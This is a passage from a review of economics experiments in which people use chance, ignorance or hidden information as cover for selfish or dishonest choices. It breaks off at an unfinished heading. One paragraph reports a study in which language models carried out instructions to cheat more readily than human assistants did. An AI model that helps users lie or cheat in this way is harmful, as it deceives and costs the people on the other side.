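U = F(1 − x, m) + t · G(x − ½)

Here x is the share of the money given away, m is the dictator's image and t measures how much the dictator cares about fairness. F rises with the money kept and with a better image, and G is highest at an equal split. Other people cannot see t, so they infer it from x, and their inference determines m.

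Below an equal split, giving more reduces fair-minded dictators' satisfaction less than selfish dictators', because fair-minded dictators also value the reduction in inequality. They can therefore set themselves apart by giving more. This stops working at one half, since a fair-minded dictator also dislikes inequality in the recipient's favour. If enough dictators care strongly about fairness, they all end up giving exactly half. Nobody gives slightly less, because the small saving would not make up for looking much less fair.

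Now suppose that with probability p chance (Andreoni and Bernheim call it "nature") overrides the dictator and imposes a low transfer, x₀, and that the recipient cannot tell whether this happened. People who see x₀ have to weigh the possibility that the dictator chose it, and is probably selfish, against the possibility that nature imposed it, in which case the dictator could be anybody. As p rises, the second possibility becomes more likely, so choosing x₀ does less damage to a dictator's image.

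For example, suppose that 30% of dictators would choose x₀ when free to decide. If nature intervenes a quarter of the time, it is responsible for 53% of the low transfers observed. If it intervenes three quarters of the time, that share rises to 91%. More dictators then choose x₀, including some who previously gave more to protect their image. Dictators in the middle can give less and still stand out from the most selfish, so some people also move away from the equal split. The model predicts that as p rises, equal splits will become rarer and more dictators will choose the amount that nature sometimes imposes.

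Andreoni and Bernheim tested this with 120 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who divided $20 in pairs. Each dictator made choices at four probabilities of intervention by nature (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75). Nature's low transfer was $0 for one group of pairs and $1 for another. At the end, everyone in the room learned who had been paired with whom and how much each recipient got, but not whether the amount came from the dictator or from nature.

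In a pilot, dictators who knew that nature would favour them tended to compensate by being generous when they could choose. Andreoni and Bernheim therefore had nature impose a high transfer as often as a low one, so that it favoured neither player on average. This did not fully work. One dictator switched between giving $1 and $19 and explained that she wanted to give both players the same opportunities.

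When nature never intervened, 57% of the dictators in the $0 group split the money equally and 30% gave nothing. As the probability rose, equal splits fell and more dictators gave nothing, as predicted. In the $1 group the shares were:

| Dictator's choice | Nature never intervenes | Nature intervenes 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split ($10) | 69% | 34% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| Nothing | 17% | 10% |

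The $1 group provides the stronger evidence. Nobody in the $0 group gave $1 at any probability, so the amount has no appeal of its own. A dictator who wanted only money would have given nothing, and one who was tired of being generous could have given $2 or $3. Giving exactly $1 makes sense mainly because chance might have produced the same gift, and these dictators paid a dollar for that cover. Two dictators went from giving nothing to giving $1 as the probability rose, which is consistent with the model because $1 had become a respectable amount to give.

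Most of the change came at the lower probabilities. In Andreoni and Bernheim's analysis, the share of people choosing the same transfer as nature showed a statistically significant increase when the probability that nature decided rose from 0 to 0.25 and again when it rose to 0.5, but not when it rose to 0.75. Cover seems to have diminishing returns, perhaps because most of the people willing to use it were already doing so at 0.5. About a third of the $1 group still split the money equally when nature made three quarters of the decisions.

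One weakness is that each dictator saw all four probabilities, which may have hinted at what the experimenters were looking for. Another is that mentioning $1 might have suggested it as a suitable gift. But $1 was also mentioned when nature never intervened, and only one of 29 dictators gave that amount.

The effect looks much smaller in a bigger and less artificial experiment by Ockenfels and Werner (2012), which Spiekermann describes. They had 701 members of the public play a dictator game over either €1,000 or €3,000 on the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. A dictator with €3,000 could give €500 and let the recipient believe it was half of €1,000. Among dictators with €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when recipients would not learn the sum, and 2.6% did so when recipients would. So about one in twenty used the disguise. Only one randomly selected pair got real money. The players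 also never met, so their reputations were less at stake than those of students whose results everybody in the room would hear.

### Risk as a reason to keep the money

Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, measured each participant's attitude to risk in several ways to separate excuses from an ordinary dislike of risk.

Exley first found the donation to charity that each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves, which might be $25 for one person. She then offered lotteries with various probabilities of paying out, some paying the participant $10 and others paying the charity the equivalent donation, and asked what sure amount the participant would accept instead. When the lottery and the sure amount went to the same recipient, participants treated risk to their own money and risk to the donation in much the same way.

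The pattern changed when participants had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity. When the donation was risky and their own payment was certain, they discounted the donation for its risk more heavily than before. When the donation was certain and their own payment was risky, they discounted their own payment less than before. A general dislike of risk would lower the value of the lottery in both cases, but these participants became more or less averse to risk depending on which favoured keeping the money.

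Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, extended this to ambiguity, where people do not know the probabilities. Participants used ambiguity as an excuse about as much as they used ordinary risk. They used it more when the donation's cost to them was unclear than when its benefit was unclear. This suggests that people do not need to know a precise error rate to use chance as an excuse, which matters because accident rates outside the laboratory are usually unknown.

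Such a reversal is a useful sign that someone is using an excuse, because no fixed set of preferences can produce it. *A Model of Justification* (2020) shows this in the 1979 film experiment described earlier. Suppose a person picks the first film over the second when they would sit alone at either, but picks the second film alone over the first film beside a disabled stranger. When both places show the same film, the person sits beside the stranger. These choices form a cycle, so they cannot come from a consistent ranking of the options.

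*A Model of Justification* proposes that the person does have a consistent ranking, with the stranger's company at the bottom, but chooses only among options that a decent person might have picked. The charitable-giving experiments by tho Pesch and Dana (2023) borrowed the film experiment's design and had 2,147 participants in all.

### Coins and dice that nobody else sees

All these excuses let people behave selfishly without saying anything false. In another group of experiments, each participant privately sees the outcome of a random draw and then reports it. A selfish participant has to lie in these experiments, but nobody can prove the lie.

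*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports studies in which participants assigned themselves and another person to two tasks. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and paid nothing. The experimenters provided a coin, suggested that flipping it would be a fair way to decide, and left the participants alone. In one study, 10 of the 20 participants flipped the coin. Nine of those ten got the better task, as did nine of the ten who did not flip.

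A fair coin favours nine or more people out of ten only about 1% of the time, so somebody almost certainly cheated, though any one of the nine may have been honest and lucky. Experimenters can estimate the amount of lying in a group even though they cannot identify a liar. If nobody lies to their own disadvantage, a fair coin should give half of the group the good outcome, plus whatever share of the losers lied. When a share w reports winning, the share of losers who lied is therefore:

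share of losers who lied = 2w − 1

With w at 90%, the estimate for Batson's participants is 80%, or four of the five people who would have lost on average.

The method needs large groups to detect moderate lying. Among 100 honest people, the share who win a coin toss has a standard deviation of five percentage points. Reported wins have to reach about 60% before the excess is clear, so a fifth of the losers could lie undetected. With 10,000 people, that share falls to 2%. The same arithmetic limits hidden defections over a long record, with many rounds in place of many people. As with a cyberattack that has several suspects, a group total gives no basis for punishing any particular member.

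In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had Swiss students roll a die in private and report the result. Students earned the number they reported in francs, except that a six paid nothing, so the reports also showed how far people lied. If everyone had been honest, about 17% would have reported each number. Instead, about 35% reported a five, the most profitable number, about 27% reported a four, and only 6.4% reported a six.

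Nobody has a financial reason to claim a six falsely, so the 6.4% who reported one were presumably honest. Honest people should roll every number equally often, which implies that they made up nearly 40% of the group. A similar calculation for the fives suggests that roughly a fifth of the group would claim a five whatever they rolled. The rest fell between these two groups. The extra fours are the most telling, because a student who lies and reports a four instead of a five gives up a franc. These students were probably giving up money to look less suspicious, as the dictators who gave $1 did.

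Many people don't lie even when chance could fully explain a false report. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people took only about a quarter of the money they could have gained by lying. At that rate, a group in the Swiss experiment would earn a little over 3 francs each on average, compared with 2.50 francs for honest reporting and 5 francs for maximal lying. Larger stakes made little difference, though the stakes were always modest compared with those of a cartel or a treaty. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest, and that neither motive alone explains the data.

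Die-rolling experiments are the best evidence against assuming that people will exploit noise whenever they can get away with it. They may still understate how often people exploit noise, because using the excuse in these experiments requires a lie. The dictators who waited for nature's $1 to cover them, or who left a folder closed, never had to lie. A firm that undercuts its partners and lets them blame weak demand doesn't have to lie either, until somebody asks. The victim is also different, because the money in die-rolling experiments usually comes from the researchers' budget, and people may feel freer to take that than another participant's money.

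*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025, *Nature*) reports 13 studies with over 8,000 participants, including die-rolling experiments in which some people reported their own rolls and others told a machine how to report for them. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. This fell to about 75% among participants who gave the machine explicit rules, such as which number to report after each roll, and to between 12% and 16% among those who only had to set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

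The rules and the goal could produce the same false reports, but a participant who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, while one who asks for profit can leave the machine to work out what that requires. The vague instruction lets the participant blame the machine, much as participants could blame the computer in the plausible-deniability treatment, except that here the machine was carrying out the participant's wishes. In another part of the work, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human assistant or a language model. The models were much more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the finding about vague goals concerns the people giving the instructions and does not depend on which model receives them.

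### Whose opinion the excuse protects

An excuse may protect people's reputation or their opinion of themselves. If reputation is what matters, making choices traceable should remove most of the excuse's effect. If people are mainly deceiving themselves, asking them to state plainly what they are about to do may work better than closer monitoring by others.

The evidence for reputation is stronger. Dictators in the *Die Welt* experiment always knew how much money they had, but fewer of them gave exactly €500 when the recipient would know too. In Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), *What you don't know won't hurt me*, about a third of participants took $9 and left rather than play a $10 dictator game in which they could have kept all $10. Leaving ensured that the recipient never learned about the game, so they gave up a dollar to avoid disappointing someone or looking mean. Hardly anyone took the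 $9 when the recipient would not have found out anyway.

Grossman (2015) tried to separate concern for social image from concern for self-image by varying what other people would learn and the probability that a dictator's choice would take effect. When a generous choice will probably not take effect, dictators can feel generous and still expect to keep most of the money, so those who care about their self-image should choose it more often. According to tho Pesch, Grossman found effects of social image but none of self-image. Partly because of this result, the theory of Fahrenwaldt and colleagues gives more weight to reputation than to changes in what people think the social norm requires or in how guilty they expect to feel.

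But some behaviour is hard to explain by reputation. In the plausible-deniability treatment, the computer cut off seven dictators before they chose. The recipient could not see who had chosen, so a dictator who took $6 at once looked no worse than one who let the computer decide. Waiting cost a selfish dictator 50 cents on average, because the computer chose the fair division half of the time. Van der Weele and colleagues suggest that those who waited may have been protecting their self-image, and note that the timer left enough time for anybody who wanted to choose. Some may still have been undecided, though, and seven people are too few to show which explanation is right.

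Batson's coin experiment also suggests that self-image matters. Nobody watched the flip, and people who wanted the better task could have taken it without using the coin, as others did. In a follow-up published in 1999, Batson's group sat some participants in front of a mirror, which tends to make people compare their behaviour with their standards. About half of the coin-flippers facing the mirror gave themselves the better task, as expected from a fair coin, even though the mirror gave nobody else any more information about the flip. The groups were again very small.

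A study by Konow (2000), which Spiekermann also discusses, suggests that people come to believe their own excuses. Pairs of participants each stuffed ten envelopes, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one of them with more money per envelope. That person then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Afterwards the same people divided money between two strangers in the same positions, with nothing to gain. After Konow excluded people whose choices did not fit the theory, 39% still favoured the stranger with the higher arbitrary credit. People who had never divided money for themselves split it equally between the strangers. The first group seems to have adopted a principle because it was profitable and then applied it sincerely, although Spiekermann points out that they may merely have sympathized with the stranger who resembled them.

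People who persuade themselves that a choice is fair may also overestimate how many others will agree. Spiekermann cites an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one player could propose an even split of $10, an $8–$2 split in their own favour or a coin toss between the two. Among proposers, 81% thought the coin toss was fair, and they guessed that 76% of recipients would agree, but only 51% did.

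The large meta-analysis of wilful ignorance gives some support to self-image as the motive but does not rule out reputation. Vu and colleagues found that people who chose to learn the consequences of their actions were about seven percentage points more generous than people who got the information automatically. This suggests that people who avoid the information would often have been generous if they had received it, that the most generous people seek it out, or both. Vu and colleagues regard the pattern as consistent with people looking for excuses to think well of themselves, but someone avoiding another person's disapproval would also prefer not to know. Double-blind procedures, such as Larson and Capra's, do not resolve this, because they hide the dictator's identity from the experimenters, but a recipient who opens an envelope with $1 inside can still think badly of whoever sent it.

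Spiekermann and Weiss (2013) proposed an explanation that doesn't involve image. Some people may sincerely believe that fairness requires sacrifices only when the harm is certain, in which case they are not just pretending to care about fairness. This could explain why some dictators feel free to choose A without looking. It does not explain why dictators would give exactly $1 once chance might have produced the same transfer, since the dictator knows what a $1 transfer does to the recipient.

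On balance, concern about what others think explains the best-controlled results, and self-image probably also matters in private settings. Neither motive affects everyone. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues note that in the original experiments about a quarter of participants were selfish without an excuse and about a third were fair even with one, so the excuse can have changed the behaviour of only some of the rest.

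### From strangers to rivals

Dictators in these experiments never deal with their recipients again, so they don't have most of the worries that rivals do. A government that violates a treaty risks losing the treaty as well as its reputation. The added risk could make noise more attractive as cover, because more depends on avoiding blame, or less attractive, because misjudging what the other side will believe would do more harm. One-shot experiments cannot show which effect is larger, and a gap of 15 or 30 percentage points in a dictator game is not an estimate of how often rivals will cheat.

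One-shot experiments cannot show whether defectors target lenient partners, because no recipient can retaliate. Even a small step towards a real relationship may change behaviour, since results conflict when the recipient has first shown trust in the other player.

An excuse also becomes less believable with repetition, as the calculations with Bayes' rule showed. Participants who play only once don't have to consider how another low transfer would look after this one, whereas rivals who meet again have to consider how another incident would look and also explain past ones, including genuine accidents.

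Rivals may also have weaker scruples. Dictators who give half to an anonymous student have no grievance against that student, whereas firms and governments often suspect each other of past breaches. A party that believes the other side cheated first can regard its own defection as fair and may feel little need to blame chance, though it would still want cover from retaliation.

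## Trust experiments that offer an excuse for not reciprocating

Unlike dictators, trustees have already gained from the other player, the investor, who gave up money and took a risk. If people feel this debt strongly, an excuse that works on dictators may fail on trustees. Two experiments tested this in a trust game, using the timer that had made dictators more selfish. Van der Weele and colleagues found that trustees ignored the excuse, but Regner (2017), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, found that they chose selfishly much more often when they had one.

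### An excuse that trustees ignored

In the trust game that van der Weele and colleagues ran in Frankfurt, both players started with 20 units, each worth 15 euro cents. The investor could send 0, 10 or 20 units, and the experimenters tripled the amount. The trustee could return either two thirds of the tripled sum, which left both players equally well off, or nothing. If the investor sent 20, both players ended up with 40 units when the trustee returned the two thirds, and the trustee had 80 and the investor none when the trustee returned nothing.

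Half of the trustees faced the same timer as the dictators in the original experiment. It usually ran out after about four seconds, and never before 3.2 seconds. If a trustee had not decided by then, the computer chose for them at random, and the investor never learned whether the trustee or the computer had decided.

The timer made almost no difference. Regner reports rates of selfish choice of 62.5% without the timer and 60.9% with it, with 64 trustees in each group. Investors trusted about as much in both groups. Trustees let the computer decide only 2 of 256 times, although it had cut off about a quarter of the dictators in the original experiment. An investor who knew these figures would have put the chance that the computer had produced a given selfish outcome at less than 1%.

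The same subjects also played a moonlighting game, which tests whether people retaliate when harmed. Both players start with 40 units, and the first mover can take 10 or 20 of the second mover's. The second mover can then pay 5 units to destroy 15 of the first mover's, or pay 10 to destroy 30 if the first mover took the larger amount. The timer had no detectable effect on punishment either. This is weaker evidence about excuses, because it is unclear how the timer should affect punishment. It could give people an excuse not to punish, though few need one, or it could hide an act of revenge.

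Van der Weele and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is more stable than generosity towards strangers. In the published version, they added that concern for image does not seem to be a key driver of reciprocity. The data only partly support the first conclusion. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect as big as the one in the original dictator game, where selfish choices rose by 29 percentage points, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. A rough 95% interval for the change in selfish choices runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 15. If the timer really raised selfish choices by 15 points, an experiment of this size would have less than a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. Vu and colleagues estimated an effect of about that size for dictators who could avoid information.

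### The same excuse when fairness is cheap

Regner kept the choice from the original dictator game: 5 points each, or 6 for the trustee and 1 for the investor. The only addition was a first step, in which the investor either let the trustee choose or took a guaranteed 2 points each.

Besides the timer, Regner tried two other excuses. In one version, the investor faced two trustees, and the unequal outcome occurred only if both chose it, so neither was solely responsible. In another, the computer overrode half of the trustees' choices and picked either outcome with equal probability, without telling the investor. After the first stage, the players swapped roles and played again.

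| Condition | Selfish trustees, first stage | Selfish trustees, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse | 1 of 16 (6%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Two trustees share responsibility | 9 of 20 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Timer, leaving out trustees it cut off | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Computer overrides half of the choices | 6 of 16 (38%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |

Regner also ran the dictator game with the same payoffs and no excuse. In the first stage, 5 of 15 dictators chose selfishly, compared with only 1 of 16 trustees, so being trusted seems to have restrained open selfishness. When trustees had an excuse, they were about as selfish as dictators without one.

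The groups were so small that if two of the 16 trustees without an excuse had chosen selfishly instead of one, the difference from the timer group would no longer have been statistically significant. In the second stage, none of the excuses had a significant effect at the 5% level. Regner relies on the first stage because playing once may have influenced how people played the second time. He also suggests that the effect may fade as people get used to an excuse. But most second-stage trustees had just been investors and were making the trustee's choice for the first time. Having been investors may have made them more considerate. With both stages combined, 34% of trustees chose selfishly with the timer and 12.5% without an excuse.

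The timer cut off 4 of the 24 first-stage trustees. Regner takes this as a sign that some wanted the computer to make the selfish choice for them, since four is significantly more than he would expect if 5% of people were simply slow. But the 5% is an assumption, and if 10% of people were slow, four cut-offs would not be unusual.

The excuses also differed in strength. At the rates in the first stage, the computer would have been responsible for about 20% of selfish outcomes with the timer and 57% with the override, yet trustees were about equally selfish in both conditions. They may have cared more about having some excuse than about how believable it was, but the groups were too small to establish that.

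### Why the results differ

The two experiments compare as follows, using only Regner's first stage:

| | Van der Weele and colleagues | Regner |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's safe option | 20 units each | 2 points each |
| Fair outcome | 30 or 40 units each | 5 points each |
| Selfish outcome (trustee, investor) | 50 and 10, or 80 and 0 | 6 and 1 |
| Trustee's gain from selfishness | 20 or 40 units | 1 point |
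| Investor's loss | 20 or 40 units | 4 points |
| Type of excuse | Timer | Timer, second trustee or override |
| Selfish without an excuse | 62.5% | 6% |
| Selfish with the timer | 60.9% | 40% |
| Trustees without an excuse, with the timer | 64, 64 | 16, 24 |
| When trustees decided | Before learning the investor's move | Before learning the investor's move |

The strategy method cannot explain the conflict, because both experiments used it. Trustees said what they would do in each possible case before learning which case applied. This may have weakened their sense of debt in both experiments, because they were responding to an imagined favour. The timer cannot explain the conflict either, since it worked in nearly the same way in both.

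The studies differ most in how selfish trustees were without an excuse. Regner suggests that van der Weele and colleagues' result reflects a ceiling effect. In comparable studies, between 59% and 78% of people chose selfishly once they had an excuse, and the rest seemed unaffected by it. In Frankfurt, 62.5% were already selfish without one, so there may have been few people left for the excuse to change. A ceiling effect would also explain why almost nobody waited for the timer, since people willing to be openly selfish have no need to let a computer make the selfish choice for them.

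However, if the ceiling on selfish choices was 78%, the timer could still have raised them by about 15 points. An experiment with 64 trustees per group would miss an effect of that size more often than not, so the high baseline and limited statistical power could together have hidden a real effect.

Much of the gap between the baselines is probably due to how much trustees had to give up to be fair. In Frankfurt, the investor gained only as much as the trustee returned. In Regner's game, a trustee who gave up 1 point gave the investor 4. When fairness requires so small a sacrifice, people who mainly want to look fair can make it, and an excuse should affect those people. When it requires a larger one, many of them may be selfish even without an excuse, and most of the trustees who still return money may be committed to doing so. If so, both findings could be correct for the exchange rates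 that the experimenters chose.

The size of the favour also differed. Regner's investors risked 1 point to gain 3, so letting the trustee choose was profitable on average if more than a quarter of trustees were fair. About 95% of first-stage investors let the trustee choose, and a trustee could easily have seen this as self-interest. An investor in Frankfurt who sent everything could lose all 20 units, and broke even on average only if half of the trustees reciprocated. Trustees who owe more may be less likely to use an excuse, though this explanation is harder to reconcile with the fact that most Frankfurt trustees kept the money.

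Chance could explain much of the rest. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the timer in Regner's first stage runs from 5 to 56 percentage points. This interval and the one for Frankfurt overlap from 5 to 15 points, so one moderate effect could have produced both results.

A single experiment could settle most of this by independently varying the timer and the amount trustees give up by being fair, and by having trustees decide after the investor has moved. Comparing trustees with dictators who face the same choices would show how much difference the investor's favour makes. The experiment would need about 150 trustees per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in selfish choices from 25% to 40%. It would need about 300 people per group to show that an excuse raises selfish choices by 15 percentage points among dictators but has no effect on trustees. Both existing studies used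 far smaller groups.

### Returning a little less

Trustees in both experiments could only be completely fair or completely selfish, but in *Actions and the self*, Regner and Matthey (2017) let trustees return any amount. Each of 128 students received €10 and made decisions as both investor and trustee. As trustees, they stated how much they would return for each possible transfer if the money was certain to arrive. They then did the same for returns that had a 90% or 80% chance of arriving and, in half of the sessions, a 50% chance. If a return did not arrive, the trustee kept the money, and the investor learned only the outcome.

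Trustees did not pay for returns that failed to arrive, so the risk of failure did not make generosity more expensive. A trustee who wanted the investor to get the same amount on average should have returned more as the risk grew. Of the 117 trustees who returned something when arrival was certain, 21 returned more as the risk grew, 55 made no change and 41 returned less.

Most trustees who returned less made small reductions instead of keeping everything. The average return was about €6.70 when arrival was certain. It fell by 25 cents when the chance of arrival was 90% and by 67 cents when the chance was 50%. This resembles the subtle cheating that Trivers described. An experiment that lets trustees return only two thirds or nothing, as in Frankfurt, cannot detect it.

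At the end, the experimenters unexpectedly let trustees choose the chance that the money they returned would reach the investor. Of the 55 who had promised the same amount throughout, 22 chose a version in which the investor might get nothing back. By Regner and Matthey's count, 40% of the 117 reciprocating trustees used an excuse.

The 40% figure is uncertain because some trustees may have chosen a version carelessly. The instructions also did not make clear whether the investor would find out which version the trustee had picked, so the experiment cannot separate concern for reputation from concern for self-image. It still suggests that excuses can affect people who reciprocate, though for most of them the amounts were small.

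### Promises behind a die roll

The trustees in these experiments could not talk to the investor, but in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) some trustees could send a written message first. The investor then either stayed out, which gave both players $5, or entered. If the investor entered, the trustee could take $14 and leave the investor with nothing, or take $10 and have the experimenters roll a die. The investor got nothing if the die showed a one and $12 otherwise. Investors never learned what the trustee had chosen, so a trustee who took the $14 could blame the die.

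Without messages, 20 of 45 trustees (44%) chose to roll, giving up $4 even though they had nearly perfect cover. When trustees could send a message, 28 of 42 (67%) chose to roll. In a version where staying out paid each player $7, trustees' messages raised the share from 25% to 49%. Messages from investors had no similar effect, so communication alone was not enough to increase rolling. Across both versions, when trustees could send messages, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no such promise.

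Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, meaning a dislike of letting others down. Suppose a trustee thinks the investor puts the probability of a roll at τ. Rolling is worth $10 to the investor on average, so a trustee who does not roll disappoints the investor by 10τ dollars. If the trustee feels each dollar of disappointment as a loss of g dollars, rolling is the better choice when:

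14 − 10gτ ≤ 10, or gτ ≥ 0.4

A promise works by raising τ. If g is 0.6, the trustee will roll only if τ is at least two thirds. Trustees who rolled thought investors expected more of them. In the $5 version with messages from trustees, their average guess was 73%, compared with 45% among those who did not roll. But the intention to roll may produce the belief, since people who intend to roll may assume that others expect it.

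Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. Ismayilov used the same die-roll game but did not deliver some of the messages. Among trustees whose message never arrived, 39% of those who had made a promise were trustworthy, compared with 11% of those who had not. An undelivered promise cannot have raised the investor's expectations, so this result fits Vanberg's explanation. But people who plan to cooperate may also simply be more likely to promise it. That cannot fully explain the results in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, because the share who rolled rose across all trustees who could send messages, counting those who promised nothing.

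A promise also makes bad luck more believable. Based on the rates in the $5 version without messages, an investor who entered and got nothing should have put the chance that the trustee had rolled at 12%. After a promise, the chance was 39%, based on the rate for both versions combined, so betrayal was still the more likely explanation.

Steven Tadelis's 2011 paper, *The Power of Shame and the Rationality of Trust*, tested whether trustees behave better when investors can see their choice, which Charness and Dufwenberg had not done. Trustees cooperated more when the investor would learn what they had chosen, and investors anticipated this and trusted more. This counts against the view that image has little to do with reciprocity, and suggests that some trustees take advantage of cover when they have it. Many others cooperate without being seen, like the 44% of trustees in Charness and Dufwenberg's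 experiment who rolled without any message.

### When trust pays despite the excuse

Trusting can still pay better than not trusting when excuses reduce an investor's return. In Regner's first stage, the timer cut the average payoff for trusting from about 4.8 points to 3.3, but the safe option paid only 2. In Frankfurt, trusting lost money even without an excuse. If 37.5% of trustees reciprocated, an investor who sent all 20 units ended up with 15 on average. In Charness and Dufwenberg's $5 version, entering earned about $4.40 on average without messages and $6.70 with messages from trustees, so communication turned a losing choice into a profitable one.

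These results give a lenient partner some reason to hope that goodwill will restrain the other side. Goodwill seems to restrain people less when defection is hidden. Regner's trustees were much less selfish than dictators when everybody could see who was responsible, but not when they had an excuse. Even so, most trustees with an excuse chose fairly.

People may also feel less obliged to repay leniency than trust. An investor's transfer is plainly a favour, but a partner who overlooks an apparent defection may seem inattentive or weak, and someone who thinks a breach went unnoticed has no reason to be grateful. If gratitude restrains people from defecting, a lenient partner should make clear that it saw the incident and chose not to retaliate.

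## Experiments on whether the harmed party gives the benefit of the doubt

An excuse protects a defector only if other people accept it. In the experiments described so far, the recipients and investors could not respond to a bad outcome, so those experiments measured how often people used an excuse but not how well it worked. In other one-shot experiments, the harmed party or an onlooker can respond.

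### Low offers from a sum of unknown size

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Rejecting a low offer therefore punishes the proposer at the responder's own expense. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that proposers offer 40–50% of the sum on average and that responders almost always accept such offers. Responders reject offers below a third often enough that such offers are a bad choice for the proposer, and the acceptance rate quickly approaches zero for offers below 20%.

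Those figures come from games in which both players know the sum. If only the proposer knows it, a low offer may come from a fair proposer with little to divide or from a greedy one with a lot. Klempt and Pull (2009), in *Generosity, Greed and Gambling*, ran this version with students in Jena. The sum was €8 with probability 1/3 and €20 with probability 2/3. Responders knew these odds and saw the offer, but not the sum.

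Consider a proposer who has €20. An even split would leave €10 for each player. The proposer could instead offer €4, which is what a fair proposer with €8 would offer, and keep €16. A responder who knew the sum would see that €4 was only a fifth of it and might well reject it. A responder who does not know the sum has to consider how many proposers use this disguise. If every proposer with €8 offers €4, and a share h of those with €20 do the same, Bayes' rule gives:

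probability that an offer of €4 is fair = 1 / (1 + 2h)

If a quarter of the proposers with €20 hide in this way, a €4 offer has a 67% chance of being fair. The chance falls to 50% if half of them hide and to 33% if all do. Rejecting the offer always costs the responder €4. A greedy proposer loses €16, while a fair one loses €4 despite having done nothing wrong. A proposer with €20 earns more on average by hiding than by splitting the money evenly if responders accept more than 62.5% of €4 offers.

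### How often proposers hide and responders accept

Many proposers have disguised a low offer as a fair share of a smaller sum. In *Two-Level Ultimatum Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Güth, Huck and Ockenfels 1996), one player made an offer to two others, who then divided it between themselves in a second ultimatum game. Only the first player knew whether the sum was large or small. Most of those with the large sum offered two thirds of the small one, which is what the other two would get if the small sum were split equally among all three.

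In Klempt and Pull's experiment, the disguise was less exact. Each of 32 proposers stated an offer for both sums. Another 32 played a dictator game with the same hidden sums, and 32 more played a "Yes-No" game, in which responders had to accept or reject without seeing the offer. Proposers in these last two games had no strategic reason to make a low offer look fair.

| Game | Average share kept of €8 | Average share kept of €20 | Proposers who kept a larger share of €20 |
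|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 57% | 67% | 13 of 32 |
| Yes-No | 75% | 80% | 3 of 32 |
| Dictator | 73% | 78% | 4 of 32 |

Klempt and Pull conclude that proposers in the ultimatum game hid their greed. The counts in the last column support this, but the average effect seems small. The share kept rose by about nine percentage points in the ultimatum game and about five in the other two, so hiding may have gained the average proposer only about €1 out of €20. Proposers in the other games also had little room to keep a larger share of the large sum, because they already kept so much of the small one.

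Most proposers also did not make the offer that would best hide how much they had. Those with €20 to divide offered €6.66 on average, and the most common offers were €7 and €10. An offer of €7 does little to make a proposer look poor, because a proposer with €8 would keep only €1 after making it. Many of these proposers seem to have been moderately greedy without trying very hard to look poor.

Responders rejected only one of the 32 offers they actually received, but the offers were too generous to show much about how responders would have treated a run of €4 offers. Even with the sum hidden, only 5 of the 32 proposers kept €17 or more of the €20, compared with 17 in the Yes-No game and 16 in the dictator game. An offer of €3 or less looks mean whichever sum the proposer has, so responders who could see the offer still had some power.

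Klempt and Pull also ran the reverse case, in which only responders knew the sum. When the sum was €20, responders earned €9.28 on average, compared with €5.86 when only proposers knew it. The excuse accounts for only part of this gap, because proposers who did not know the sum had their own reason to ask for less. If they asked for €8 or more and the sum turned out to be €8, they would get nothing.

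People also hide for reasons other than fear of rejection. In the *Die Welt* dictator game, described earlier, recipients could not reject anything, yet some dictators with €3,000 gave €500, exactly half of €1,000. Ockenfels and Werner (2011), in *'Hiding behind a small cake' in a newspaper dictator game*, also looked at the dictators who gave some of the €3,000, but no more than €500. Nearly 40% of these dictators gave the same percentage of both sums when recipients would learn the sum, compared with only about 16% when recipients would not.

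In most of these games, a proposer can deceive the responder with a low offer alone, without saying anything false. *Implicit vs. explicit deception in ultimatum games with incomplete information* (Kriss, Nagel and Weber, 2013) found that proposers deceived responders more when they had to make a statement about the sum than when responders could infer it only from the offer. The die-rolling experiments suggest the opposite, that people become more honest when they have to put a lie into words. A greedy proposer who has to speak may see no choice except to lie or invite rejection, whereas one who can keep quiet may settle for a vaguely low offer. If so, demanding an explanation after a suspicious event could produce more lies without improving behaviour.

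### Accepting an excuse without believing it

When the sum being divided can fall anywhere in a known range, widening the range leads proposers to offer less and responders to reject less often. Responders still guess the sum quite accurately from the offer alone, so those who accept a low offer have not necessarily been fooled. Responders seem to need more certainty to give up money to punish a proposer than to form an opinion about the sum.

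Some people choose not to find out whether an offer is unfair. In the experiment in *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers*, a responder might be offered 10 cents without knowing whether the proposer had received 20 cents or 100. Responders could click a button to find out for free. Fifty-three percent did not click, and they rejected only 6% of their offers. Those who clicked rejected significantly more of the unfair offers.

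According to the researchers, responders avoid the information because they expect to feel an urge to reject an unfair offer and want to keep the money. The low rejection rate does not prove that ignorance made anyone more accepting, because people who would have accepted anyway had no use for the information. Either way, a greedy proposer benefits. Responders who avoided the information protected the proposer's excuse, much as the dictators who left the recipient's payoffs hidden protected their own. A cartel member or treaty partner with a lot to lose from a confrontation might have a similar reason not to investigate very hard.

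### Ignorance as a partial defence

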